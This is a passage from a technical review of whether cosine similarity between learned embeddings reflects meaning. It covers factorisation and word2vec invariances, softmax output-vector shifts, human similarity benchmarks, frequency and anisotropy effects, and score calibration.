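Separate penalties remove the freedom because stretching changes the sizes of the embeddings. In the example, the squares of all the users' and films' coordinates add up to 14 in the first row of the table, 22.9 in the second and 28.2 in the third. The lowest total possible with the right predictions is 12, with the films at about (1.41, 1) and (1.41, −1) and a cosine of 1/3. Rotating all the embeddings together would change neither the total nor the cosines.

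The product penalty has its strangest consequence when the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items. Singular value decomposition, the method behind latent semantic analysis, writes the data as X = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths σ of the patterns in the data and V describes the items. The best product is then

ABᵀ = V × diag(1/(1 + λ/σ²)) × Vᵀ

where "diag" is a diagonal matrix of factors that shrink weak patterns more than strong ones. Since D is arbitrary, we can put all the shrinking into A and let B be V itself. With as many dimensions as items, the rows of V are at right angles to one another, so every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item and is similar only to itself. The predictions are still as good as the model can make them. In this version even the cosine between a user and an item ranks the items for each user exactly as the predictions do.

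We could equally well put all the shrinking into B. For Ann and Ben's films, the pattern strengths are 4 and 2, so with λ = 4 the shrinking factors are 0.8 and 0.5. The films' embeddings are then proportional to (0.8, 0.5) and (0.8, −0.5), and their cosine is 0.44. The data, the penalty and the predictions are the same as in the version with a cosine of 0.

Practical systems use far fewer dimensions than items, so Steck and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 dimensions. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items, with each item in one of five clusters. Items differed in popularity, and users consumed more from the clusters they liked. If cosine is a good measure of similarity, items in the same cluster should have high cosines. Steck and colleagues trained one model with the product penalty and plotted its cosines under three reasonable choices of D, alongside those of a model with separate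 penalties. The patterns looked very different. They compared the plots by eye and didn't score how well each one recovered the clusters. The simulation shows that the choice of D matters with few dimensions too, but it doesn't measure how often an engineer would get a bad result.

Steck and colleagues attributed the problem to the freedom in the embeddings rather than to cosine similarity itself. They suggested training a model on cosines from the start, or taking cosines between rows of predictions instead of embeddings. The cosine between Ann's predictions, (3, 1), and Ben's, (1, 3), is 0.6 whatever D is.

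They also left open whether the cosines from the model with separate penalties, which are unique, are the best measure of semantic similarity. Their formula gives a reason for doubt. For Ann and Ben's films, the cosine is 1/(3 − λ) when λ is below 2, which is about 0.33 for a very small λ, 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.67 for λ = 1.5. Engineers usually choose λ to improve predictions, so the cosine could double for reasons that have nothing to do with the films.

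### Training on the unit sphere

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts this mathematics but thinks the warning against cosine similarity goes too far. He argues that the problem comes from using a measure that played no part in training, and that keeping every embedding at length 1 throughout training fixes it. The embeddings then lie on a sphere of radius 1, and stretching a dimension would push them off it.

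Bouhsine's position is closer to that of Steck and colleagues than his title suggests, since they had also proposed training on cosines. He adds that it doesn't help to train with dot products and then rescale the finished embeddings to length 1, as some engineers do. The cosine already divides by length, so rescaling leaves every cosine unchanged and doesn't remove the effect of any stretch that training happened to produce.

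He also shows that, for embeddings of length 1, one minus the cosine equals half the squared straight-line distance. For example, two embeddings with a cosine of 0.8 have a squared distance of 0.4. Nearest-neighbour searches by cosine and by distance therefore return the same results. This is useful when building a search engine, but it doesn't show whether the results are alike in meaning.

A diagonal stretch can change the cosine between two items while keeping both embeddings at length 1. This contradicts Bouhsine's main proposition, that if the items' embeddings have length 1, any diagonal stretch moves at least one of them off the sphere. For example, two items at (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have squared coordinates of 0.5. A stretch that multiplies the squared coordinates by 1.5 in the first dimension and 0.5 in the second changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. These still add up to 1, so both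 items remain on the sphere, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the users' coordinates are rescaled to compensate, which his proposition allows, every prediction stays the same.

The proof goes wrong where it subtracts one length condition from another. For each item, the changes in the squared coordinates must add up to zero. Bouhsine concludes that the item must have a zero in every dimension that changes, but a gain in one dimension can cancel a loss in another, as it does here.

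The proposition becomes true if the items are varied enough. A third item at (0.6, 0.8) would have a squared length of 1.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.86 after the same stretch, so it would no longer lie on the sphere. In k dimensions, ruling out every diagonal stretch takes k items whose lists of squared coordinates are linearly independent, meaning no list is a weighted sum of the others. Embeddings can also be distorted along slanted directions, and ruling out everything except rotations takes at least k(k + 1)/2 suitably placed items, which is 3 in two dimensions but 45,150 in 300. A large vocabulary or catalogue will usually have enough such items, but a small one may not.

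A better argument for sentence embeddings from contrastive training is that the same network usually embeds both texts of a pair, and the training formula contains the cosine between them. Stretching the embeddings in a way that changed these cosines would generally change how well the model separates paired texts from unrelated ones, so the training constrains the cosines. Bouhsine is right that the problem Steck and colleagues found does not carry over to such models, though his proposition is not quite the reason.

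### Word2vec

Word2vec's training constrains its lists even less than the recommender's training does. Its training formula contains only dot products between a target list and a neighbour list, and the PMI table that Levy and Goldberg derived fixes only those products. Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018) pointed out in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* that multiplying all the target lists by any invertible matrix M, and the neighbour lists by the inverse of its transpose, leaves the training score unchanged. M can mix dimensions as well as stretch them.

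In their example, three words are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and the first two have a cosine of 0. One choice of M moves the words to (0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375), which raises that cosine to 0.99. Word2vec's training formula gives both versions the same score.

With 300 dimensions, M has 90,000 numbers, and one can choose them almost freely. Many choices only rotate the embeddings or change their overall size, which leaves the cosines unchanged. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, calculated that d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines remain, which is 45,149 for 300 dimensions. They found the same freedom in latent semantic analysis and in GloVe, another popular static embedding method. Users of latent semantic analysis often multiply each dimension by some power of its pattern strength and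 pick the power that does best on a test. Carrington and colleagues showed that users who do this are searching along a single line through a huge set of equally good solutions.

In practice, word2vec's cosines are not arbitrary. Carrington and colleagues randomly distorted trained GloVe embeddings 1,000 times for each combination of distortion type and set of human ratings. The original embeddings agreed with the ratings better than most of the distorted versions did. Part of the reason may be that some random stretches nearly erase whole dimensions. Even so, the result suggests that training does not select a solution at random from those with the same score.

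The training procedure can explain this. It starts from small random numbers and improves them step by step, so it tends to reach a particular kind of solution among the many that the formula permits. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, analysed a simplified model that learns to predict the next word. They found that its word and context embeddings converge to those given by a singular value decomposition of a table of which words can follow which contexts. They also found that the model learns the stronger patterns first, as Karkada and colleagues' simplified word2vec did.

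The cosines from such models depend on both the data and the training procedure, and changing the procedure may change them without making the predictions any better or worse. Bouhsine goes too far in calling them artefacts of the procedure and not of the data, because the procedure responds to the data.

Engineers can also remove the freedom. Mu and colleagues penalised each of the two sets of lists separately, as in the recommender, and proved that only rotations and reflections then leave the score unchanged, provided the embeddings use all their dimensions. They trained the model with and without the penalty on 128 million words of Wikipedia and tested it on 19,544 analogy questions, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". With 300 dimensions, the penalty raised the share of correct answers from 67.7 to 69.1 per cent. With 100 dimensions, it made almost no difference. Penalties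 like this often improve models by keeping them from fitting accidents in the text, so the gain may not come from removing the freedom.

Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, had to rule out rotations too, because they wanted to measure the uncertainty in each coordinate. They fixed the neighbour lists of K words before training, where K is the number of dimensions, and let training determine everything else. They proved that each set of predictions then comes from only one set of embeddings. They also proved that almost any values will do for the fixed lists, as long as the lists are linearly independent, because the model can make the same predictions with any of them. But different values give different cosines between the target lists, so fixing the lists makes the cosines unique without showing that they are the right ones.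 In practice, they avoided an arbitrary choice by first training a model in the ordinary way and copying K lists from it.

### Hidden layers

The same reasoning applies inside larger networks. Suppose a hidden layer turns an input into a list of numbers h, and the next step multiplies h by a matrix of weights W to get Wh. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, shows that replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, for any invertible matrix D, leaves the result unchanged. However, the cosines between the lists for different inputs will usually change.

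Cain tried this on two small image classifiers, one that recognised handwritten digits and one that sorted colour photographs into ten classes. After he distorted a hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the weights to compensate, it gave the same answer as before for every test image, but the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average. In the photograph classifier, the cosines changed by 0.05 on average. Stronger distortions had larger effects. When the distortion stretched one direction 20 times as much as another, 37 per cent of the photographs had a different nearest neighbour.

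Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. He measured the overlap by dividing the number of neighbours the two lists share by the number of distinct neighbours in either list. In both classifiers, the overlap was about 0.72. Two lists of ten that share 8.4 neighbours have this overlap (8.4/11.6 = 0.72), so about 16 per cent of the neighbours changed. Cain mistakenly reads the overlap as meaning that about 28 per cent changed.

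These experiments confirm what the algebra implies, but they don't show how much cosines differ between separately trained networks. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this question for networks that choose among many possible outputs, including language models. They start from a known theorem about two models that give exactly the same probabilities for every input. The final hidden lists of such models can differ only by an invertible matrix like Cain's D, as long as the lists use every dimension of the space. GPT-2 should easily meet this condition because it has far fewer dimensions than the roughly 50,000 words and word fragments it chooses among.

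Separately trained models never agree exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have almost the same probabilities even when no such matrix can turn one model's hidden lists into the other's. In their construction, one model places each group of inputs close to the output vector of the right answer, and a second model rearranges the groups along with their output vectors. As the output vectors grow longer, both models give the right answers probabilities closer to 1, so their predictions converge, but the groups still have different neighbours in each model. Nielsen and colleagues also found large differences between image classifiers that performed about equally well. In experiments on invented data, wider networks had more similar hidden lists, which suggests that large models may be more consistent than the theorem requires.

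Cain's argument does not transfer directly to every layer of a transformer, because it assumes that only a table of weights acts on the distorted list. Many layers of a transformer read from the same running list and add to it, so all of them would have to compensate for the distortion. Transformers also rescale this list between steps according to the size of its numbers, and stretching the list would generally change the result. Cain acknowledges that these features may limit the freedom to distort the list and leaves transformers for later work.

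### The output words of a language model

The final step of a language model has another kind of freedom. The model has an output vector for every word in its vocabulary. To predict the next word, it takes the dot product of its last hidden list h with each output vector u, which gives each word a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(h · uᵢ) / Σ exp(h · uⱼ)

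where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Nielsen and Grivas (2026), in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, proved that we can take any two output vectors and build another model with exactly the same probabilities in which their cosine is 1 or −1.

The idea behind the proof comes from *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026), which adds the same vector c to every output vector. This adds h · c to every word's score, so exp(h · c) appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, and nothing else in the model has to change.

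Suppose "dog" has the output vector (1, 0) and "cat" has (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) to both gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1. Adding (1, −2) to the original vectors instead gives (2, −2) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 1. Each addition places the origin on the line through the two vectors' endpoints. The vectors point in opposite directions if the origin is between the endpoints and in the same direction if it is beyond one of them.

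The proof requires the two output vectors to be different, because identical vectors remain identical after any shift. A single shift can set only one pair's cosine as desired, though it changes the others too. The proof also requires the model to use softmax. Nielsen and Grivas class word2vec as a sigmoid classifier, which turns each score into a probability separately, so adding the same amount to every score would change its predictions. One can stretch and mix word2vec's dimensions without changing its predictions, but one can't shift its output vectors in this way.

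The proof also requires that the output vectors can move without changing the rest of the model, including its input embeddings. *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains that some models learn separate input and output tables, while "tied" models use one table for both. In a model with separate tables, the proof applies only to the output table. In a tied model, adding c to every vector in the table also changes the input, so something else has to cancel the change. GPT-2 is tied, but it adds a learned position vector to each word's embedding, and subtracting c from every position vector would cancel the shift exactly. A tied model without learned position vectors may have no equally simple way to compensate.

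Subtracting the average output vector from each output vector, called centring, removes the freedom to shift them. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), a study of when models have similar hidden lists, assumes centred vectors. But Nielsen points out that outputs whose centred vectors have a low cosine can still have high probabilities for the same inputs, and that giving all the vectors the same length does not prevent this.

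In a vocabulary of four words, "dog" could be at (1, 1), "cat" at (1, −1), "rock" at (−1, 1) and "cloud" at (−1, −1). These vectors are centred and have equal lengths, and "dog" has a cosine of 0 with both "cat" and "rock". If the model's texts only ever produce the hidden lists (10, 0) and (−10, 0), then "dog" and "cat" each have a probability of almost exactly one half for the first list, and "rock" and "cloud" do for the second. "Dog" and "cat" are therefore interchangeable in every context, while "dog" and "rock" never fit the same one, although the two pairs have the same cosine. This difference depends on which hidden lists occur, and the output vectors alone do not contain that information.

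Nielsen and Grivas show that in a sigmoid classifier that can attach several labels to one input, the cosines between output vectors still determine which combinations of labels are possible. A label applies when its score is positive, so two labels with a cosine of −1 can never apply together, because any input that gives one a positive score gives the other a negative one. For softmax, the cosines don't determine which rankings of words are possible. Suppose three words have output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third word can come first, for instance when h is (1, 1). If we shorten its vector to (0.5, 0.5), all the cosines stay the same, but its score is always the average of the other two, so it can never come first alone. Finding the possible rankings requires the cosines between differences of output vectors, such as "dog" minus "cat" and "dog" minus "rock".

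Nielsen concludes that nobody should use cosines between output vectors to explain a model's probabilities. This is a sound warning about what the cosines imply by themselves, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated to meaning in the models people train. The proof establishes that an equivalent model with different cosines exists, not that training would ever produce it. GloVe's agreement with human ratings shows that training can favour informative solutions among many equivalent ones.

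### Unique cosines and meaning

Since the freedom comes from the choice of coordinates, one could agree on a standard choice. Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the hidden lists so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitened cosines are well defined because they are the same whatever D someone applied beforehand. But whitening gives a direction in which the lists hardly vary the same weight as the direction in which they vary most. In Cain's digit classifier, the largest variance was 36.6 and the smallest about 0.015, so whitening stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weakest direction is mostly noise, that noise then affects the cosine as much as any other direction does.

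Whitening Ann and Ben's films in any row of the table gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), apart from overall scale, so their cosine is always 0. The same happens in any model with as many dimensions as items, because whitening puts all the items at right angles. The cosine is then unique, but it is 0 for two nearly identical films as well as for two films with nothing in common.

Carrington and colleagues tried a similar standard choice of coordinates on full-sized word embeddings. For word2vec, it raised the correlation with the SimLex-999 similarity ratings from 0.44 to 0.48 but lowered the correlation with another set of ratings, WordSim-353, from 0.70 to 0.65.

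Training on the sphere avoids these problems, but what the cosine measures still depends on the training pairs. Bouhsine says that the cosines of sentence-transformers, a widely used family of sentence-embedding models, reflect genuine semantic relationships because the training normalises the embeddings. Normalising can make the cosine well defined, but it would do the same for the same network trained on randomly paired sentences. One member of the family, all-mpnet-base, nearly always failed Blair and colleagues' test on rewritten opinions.

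*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tests more directly whether cosines give the right weight to each dimension. It compares how well embedding models capture the relations between written measurements. Because the cosine weights every dimension equally, the study also fitted a linear probe that could weight them differently, and tested it on held-out examples. For the contrastively trained model e5-large-v2, the rank correlation with the correct relations rose from 0.36 with the cosine to 0.48 with the probe. Across all the models the gain was smaller, from 0.33 to 0.36. Some of these models evidently contain information about quantities that their cosines underweight, which a proof that the cosines are unique would not have revealed.

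## Whether cosine scores agree with human judgements of similarity

A cosine can be well defined and still not follow what people mean by similarity. To check, researchers compare the cosines with people's average ratings of the same pairs. Most compare only the order of the pairs, using Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the pairs once by rating and once by cosine, take the difference d between each pair's two ranks, and compute

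ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In this example the ratings come from SimLex-999 and the cosines are invented:

| Pair | Human rating | Cosine | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| student, pupil | 9.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| win, dominate | 5.68 | 0.50 | 2 |
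| leave, enter | 1.38 | 0.60 | 0 |
| smart, dumb | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2 |
| dirty, narrow | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Adding 0.1 to every cosine would leave ρ at 0.6, because the order of the pairs would stay the same. A high rank correlation is therefore evidence that a model orders pairs as people do, but not that a cosine of 0.8 has any particular meaning.

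### What the raters had to judge

WordSim-353, released in 2002, contains 353 pairs of English words. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) reports that 13 people rated 153 of the pairs and 16 rated the other 200, from 0 for totally unrelated words to 10 for very closely related or identical ones. The instructions used the word "similarity" but told raters to count opposites as similar, so the ratings mostly measure relatedness. For example, "coffee" and "cup" score 6.8, higher than "car" and "train".

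Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) thought this penalised models for getting similarity right, and built *SimLex-999* to separate similarity from association. They took 900 pairs from an experiment in which people had named one word on seeing the other, so all were associated to some degree, and added 99 unassociated pairs. They recruited 500 people in the United States and showed them examples of synonyms, such as "cup" and "mug", and of words that are related but not similar, such as "car" and "tyre". Each person rated 119 pairs by moving a slider. Excluding inconsistent raters left at least 36 ratings for every pair.

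People rated "coast" and "shore" at about 9 in both WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, but they rated "clothes" and "closet" at 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999. To test whether the instructions caused such differences, Hill and colleagues had 100 more people rate the WordSim-353 pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. For pairs that other researchers had classified as similar or unrelated, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the old ones. For pairs classified as related but not similar, or as unrelated, the correlation was only 0.38. The word pairs were the same both times, so agreement with human judgement depends a good deal on what people were asked to judge.

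People also disagree with one another, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.61 for WordSim-353 and 0.67 for SimLex-999. Models are compared with the average of many raters, which is less noisy than any one rater, so they can score above these figures, which researchers often treat as the highest possible score. A fairer benchmark is the correlation between one rater and the average of the others, which is about 0.76 for WordSim-353 and 0.78 for SimLex-999.

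For sentences, the usual collection is the STS Benchmark (for "semantic textual similarity"), which Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*. It has 8,628 pairs of English sentences from news, image captions and online forums, rated from 0 to 5. A 5 means the sentences are equivalent, as in "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin". A 3 means they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and a 1 means they only share a topic. For the newest pairs, the score is the average of five people's ratings. The scale measures overlap in meaning, so the benchmark is closer to SimLex-999 than to WordSim-353.

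### Scores then and now

In 2014, Hill and colleagues found correlations between 0.10 and 0.41 on SimLex-999 for the models they tested, and every model did better on WordSim-353. Huang and colleagues' model had a published correlation of 0.71 on WordSim-353, above the 0.61 between two raters, yet it came last on SimLex-999. Results on WordSim-353 alone could have made the problem look nearly solved. The models' scores matched human ratings of how related two words are much better than ratings of how similar their meanings are.

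*One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), a test of seven current embedding models, still describes SimLex-999 as the hardest of the common word collections, but scores on it are now closer to those on other collections. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), cosines between concept representations taken from a large language model reached 0.71 on SimLex-999 and 0.67 on MTurk-771, a collection of relatedness ratings. Older embeddings did better on relatedness. FastText, a static method, scored 0.75 on MTurk-771, while the best older model on SimLex-999, BERT, scored 0.58. The newer score of 0.71 on SimLex-999 is higher than the agreement between two raters but lower than the 0.78 agreement between a typical rater and all the others.

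Scores for sentences have risen further. In 2017, averaging word2vec embeddings gave a correlation of 0.57 on the STS Benchmark's test pairs, and averaging GloVe embeddings gave 0.41. The best competing system reached 0.81 by combining several networks with hand-built features such as word alignment. (These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the scores follow a straight line and not only whether the order matches.)

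In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) tested 26 embedding models on parts of ten sentence-similarity collections, including the STS Benchmark. The best average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.888, for Qwen3-Embedding-4B. They also had ten large language models rate each pair of sentences directly, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.885. The cosine between separately computed embeddings thus matched human ratings about as well as a large model that could compare the sentences word by word. Both scores may be close to the limit that noise in the ratings allows.

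Some of this agreement depends on the exact wording of the test sentences. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the sentences in several such collections and kept the original human ratings. The average scores of three Qwen3 embedding models fell by between 4 and 6 points out of 100, and the largest model's score fell from 84.9 to 79.9. Paraphrases often change the meaning slightly, which could lower the score of even a model that responded only to meaning, so the drop is probably an upper estimate of the effect of wording.

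### Frequent words

Word frequency also affects the cosine. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that BERT's cosines are too low for common words. They used 5,423 pairs of short texts that share a target word, such as "carry" in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". Experts had already labelled each pair by whether the word means the same thing in both texts, which it does not in this example.

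Zhou and colleagues analysed the same-meaning and different-meaning pairs separately, so that differences in the experts' labels could not produce an effect within either group. They estimated how often each word occurred in BERT's training text and fitted a straight line predicting the cosine of its two contextual embeddings. For the same-meaning pairs the line was

cosine = 1.008 − 0.011 × log₂(frequency)

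so each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the expected cosine by 0.011. A word that occurs about 33,000 times would have an expected cosine of 0.84, and one that occurs a million times 0.79, though both have the same meaning in their two texts. For different-meaning pairs the decrease was 0.014 per doubling. Common words tend to have more senses, so Zhou and colleagues also controlled for the number of senses in a dictionary, for whether the word was a noun or a verb, and for whether it had the same form in both texts. The decreases hardly changed, at 0.010 and 0.013.

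Cosine can understate the similarity of frequent words, which can matter when someone uses a fixed threshold. With 0.8 as the minimum for "same meaning", 25 per cent of the pairs in the most frequent tenth qualified by cosine, whereas experts had labelled 54 per cent of them as having the same meaning. The overall effect of word frequency is smaller. Frequency alone accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in the cosines. In a second dataset, where people had rated the similarity of words in context, adding frequency to a formula that already included the cosine raised the share of variation it explained from 44.3 to only 44.6 per cent.

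Zhou and colleagues think common words have lower cosines because BERT's embeddings of a common word are more spread out. They took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and measured the smallest ball that contained all ten embeddings. The ball's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Their argument for why a larger ball lowers the cosine covers only two dimensions, and they say it does not explain why different occurrences of the same common word have low cosines with each other.

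Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023) proposed a correction in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*. They noticed that common words have longer embeddings and attributed the low scores to cosine's division by length. Their formula multiplies each length by 1 + m(b − log frequency), where m and b are constants fitted to labelled pairs. The factor is below 1 for common words, so their scores rise. On same-meaning pairs, the correlation between frequency and score weakened from −0.30 to −0.14. On new pairs, the share of same-meaning cases that the method found rose from 75 to 84 per cent, but the share of its "same" labels that were correct fell from 64 to 61 per cent.

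The correction helps, but length cannot be the explanation, because changing an embedding's length does not change its cosines. The angles must be wider for common words, and the formula compensates for the wider angles without explaining them. Both studies used only BERT, so their coefficients may not apply to newer sentence-embedding models.

### Crowded embeddings

In many models even unrelated texts have a high cosine, which is the most familiar sign of anisotropy. Random directions would have cosines near 0. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) computed the cosines between all the input embeddings in each of 13 transformers and found averages from 0.02 in one version of RoBERTa to 0.53 in DistilBERT. The average can be much higher for whole sentences. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) found an average cosine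 of 0.996 between random sentences in GPT-2.

A high average cosine does not necessarily put pairs in the wrong order. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared part of length 1.5 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If two individual parts have a cosine of c, the whole embeddings have a cosine of (2.25 + c)/3.25. Unrelated texts, with c = 0, score 0.69, and similar ones, with c = 0.8, score 0.94. The shared part raises the scores and narrows the gaps between them, but does not change their order.

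Cosine similarity can rank sentence pairs differently from people when embeddings vary far more in one direction than in the others. For example, a sentence might have the embedding (10, 1, 0), its paraphrase (2, 1, 0) and an unrelated sentence (10, 0, 1), where the first number has nothing to do with meaning. The sentence's cosine is 0.93 with its paraphrase and 0.99 with the unrelated sentence. If we delete the first number, the cosines become 1 and 0.

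One standard remedy is to delete the strongest directions, which Mu and Viswanath proposed for word embeddings in 2018. Whitening, described earlier, goes further but can amplify noise. Contrastive training usually prevents much of the problem because it pushes unrelated texts apart. Another option is to keep the embeddings and replace cosine with a formula that is less sensitive to large numbers.

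Parupudi tested when such a replacement helps, using 19 formulas with no constants to fit, 19 models and seven datasets of sentence pairs. Three datasets had similarity ratings, two had labels for paraphrases, and two had labels for whether one sentence implies the other. For each model he calculated the share of total variance in its most variable dimension. He called a model well spread if this share was below 1 per cent and crowded if it was above.

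The best alternative beat the cosine in rank correlation with human judgements by an average of 0.001 on the ten well-spread models and 0.055 on the nine crowded ones. The most successful formula replaces each number in an embedding with its rank among the embedding's other numbers, then computes the rank correlation between the two embeddings. A huge number therefore counts only as the largest. In the example above, the sentence and its paraphrase have their numbers in the same order, so they score 1, while the unrelated sentence scores 0.5. Formulas that add up absolute differences also did well, because they don't square large gaps.

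Across the 19 models, the variance share and the size of the gain had a rank correlation of 0.86. Parupudi then deleted the ten strongest directions from the crowded models. The cosine's average correlation with the human labels rose from 0.32 to 0.42, and the alternatives' advantage over it shrank by 87 per cent. Deleting ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10 per cent. This is good evidence that the dominant directions caused most of the cosine's disadvantage, though deleting them also removes whatever else they contain. On the well-spread models, deleting the strongest directions slightly lowered the correlation, so those directions evidently carried useful information.

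The spread of variance across a model's dimensions was a more reliable guide than the type of training to whether alternatives to cosine would help. They helped E5-Mistral, which is contrastively trained but has unevenly spread variance, and did not help multilingual BERT, which has had no contrastive training but has well-spread variance. The average cosine can mislead, as in E5-large, where random sentences score 0.70 but cosine works well and the most variable dimension has only 0.2 per cent of the variance.

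The rank formula also did better than the cosine on the language-model concept representations from 2025, raising their SimLex-999 correlation from 0.71 to 0.77, but it made almost no difference for FastText or BERT. Parupudi's result supports using the cosine for most models built to compare sentences, at least against other ready-made formulas. Formulas fitted to a particular purpose, such as the projection that Blair and colleagues learned from people's votes, could still do better. Changing the formula cannot make up for a poor model, since even the best alternatives averaged about 0.38 on the crowded models, while the cosine averaged 0.60 on the well-spread ones.

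### Why 0.8 means different things in different models

Models that order pairs about equally well can still give them very different scores. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six widely used sentence-embedding models on the 1,379 test pairs of the STS Benchmark. The models' rank correlations with the human ratings were all between 0.81 and 0.86. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8 was between 0.70 and 0.76 for three of the models, but about 0.2 for e5-base and gte-base.

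When software treats any pair above a fixed cosine as a duplicate, the number of pairs it accepts depends heavily on the embedding model. People rated 24.5 per cent of the test pairs at 0.8 or higher. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 per cent of the test pairs with all-mpnet-base and 84.5 per cent with gte-base.

The temperature τ used in contrastive training is part of the reason. E5 was trained at τ = 0.01, where a cosine difference of 0.02 between matching and non-matching pairs has the same effect on the loss as a difference of 0.1 at τ = 0.05. A model trained this way can therefore tell the pairs apart while keeping all its cosines in a narrow band, and nothing in the training requires that band to be near 0.

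Tacheny's solution is to leave the embeddings and cosines as they are and translate each model's scores to the human scale. For each model he fitted an increasing function g to 5,749 rated training pairs, choosing the one that made the squared differences between g(cosine) and the human rating as small as possible. The simplest function he used was an S-shaped curve,

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

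where s is the cosine, a controls how far the curve stretches the model's range and b shifts it. As an invented example, take one model with a = 7 and b = −4.2, and another with a = 25 and b = −21.5. A cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.80 in the first model but only 0.18 in the second, where it takes a cosine of 0.92 to reach 0.82.

Monotone calibration adjusts cosine scores with a function that only increases, so it never reverses the order of two pairs. A search returns the same results in the same order, and the rank correlation with human ratings stays the same. Tacheny also tried a more flexible curve and a step function, which can turn different cosines into ties, and got nearly the same results. Calibration reduced the average gap between scores and ratings on the test pairs from as much as 0.36 to between 0.01 and 0.04. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people had also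 rated at least 0.8 rose from between 29 and 73 per cent, depending on the model, to between 79 and 86 per cent.

Any two of the models disagreed, in 8 to 15 per cent of comparisons, about which of two test pairs was more similar. Calibration cannot remove these disagreements, because an increasing function keeps each model's scores in the same order.

The calibrated scale also depends on the ratings used to fit it. Tacheny applied the same calibration functions to two collections in which people had rated how related sentences were. The calibrated scores were too low for every model. On one collection, the average gap between all-mpnet-base's scores and the human ratings was about 0.11, compared with 0.04 before calibration. He suggests this is because sentences can be related without saying the same thing, as with the words in WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. He could not test this properly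 because the collections differed in their sentences as well as their rating instructions. The models still agreed with one another about as well as before, so calibration remained useful for comparing them.

### What a high correlation can show about meaning

A correlation near 0.9 is strong evidence that the cosine follows similarity of meaning across ordinary short texts, as long as simpler cues, most obviously shared words, could not produce it. Cer and colleagues computed a baseline using only the words that appeared in each sentence, with machine translation for pairs in different languages. Its average correlation with the ratings was 0.54, so a correlation of 0.5 on such data would be weak evidence that the cosine reflects meaning. Current models do far better, so they must use more than exact word matches.

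A model can also make a consistent error and still correlate highly with human judgements. Suppose it orders the 1,379 test pairs perfectly except for 20 that people ranked in the middle, which it puts at the very top. Its rank correlation would still be about 0.98. Those 20 might be the only pairs in which a small change of wording alters what a sentence claims, in which case the model would get every such pair wrong despite its high score. Finding such errors requires tests made up of the difficult cases.

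Agreement with similarity ratings also does not guarantee that a model is good at other tasks that involve meaning. Among the embedding models that El Assadi and colleagues tested, SFR-2 was the best at sorting texts into categories and at grouping them by subject, but it averaged 0.78 on sentence similarity. Jina-v5-Nano, a model less than a thirtieth of its size, averaged 0.87.

As with the TOEFL synonym questions, a program could also match every rating without having any way to tell a coast from a closet.

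## Whether embeddings separate synonyms, opposites and categories

A model can rank most word pairs as people do and still misjudge nearly every pair of one kind. Opposites are the best-known case. In SimLex-999, people rated the similarity of "smart" and "dumb" at 0.6 out of 10, but models often give opposites cosines as high as those of synonyms. Cosine also does not show which of two words is the broader term, as with "dog" and "animal".

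### Why opposites lie close together

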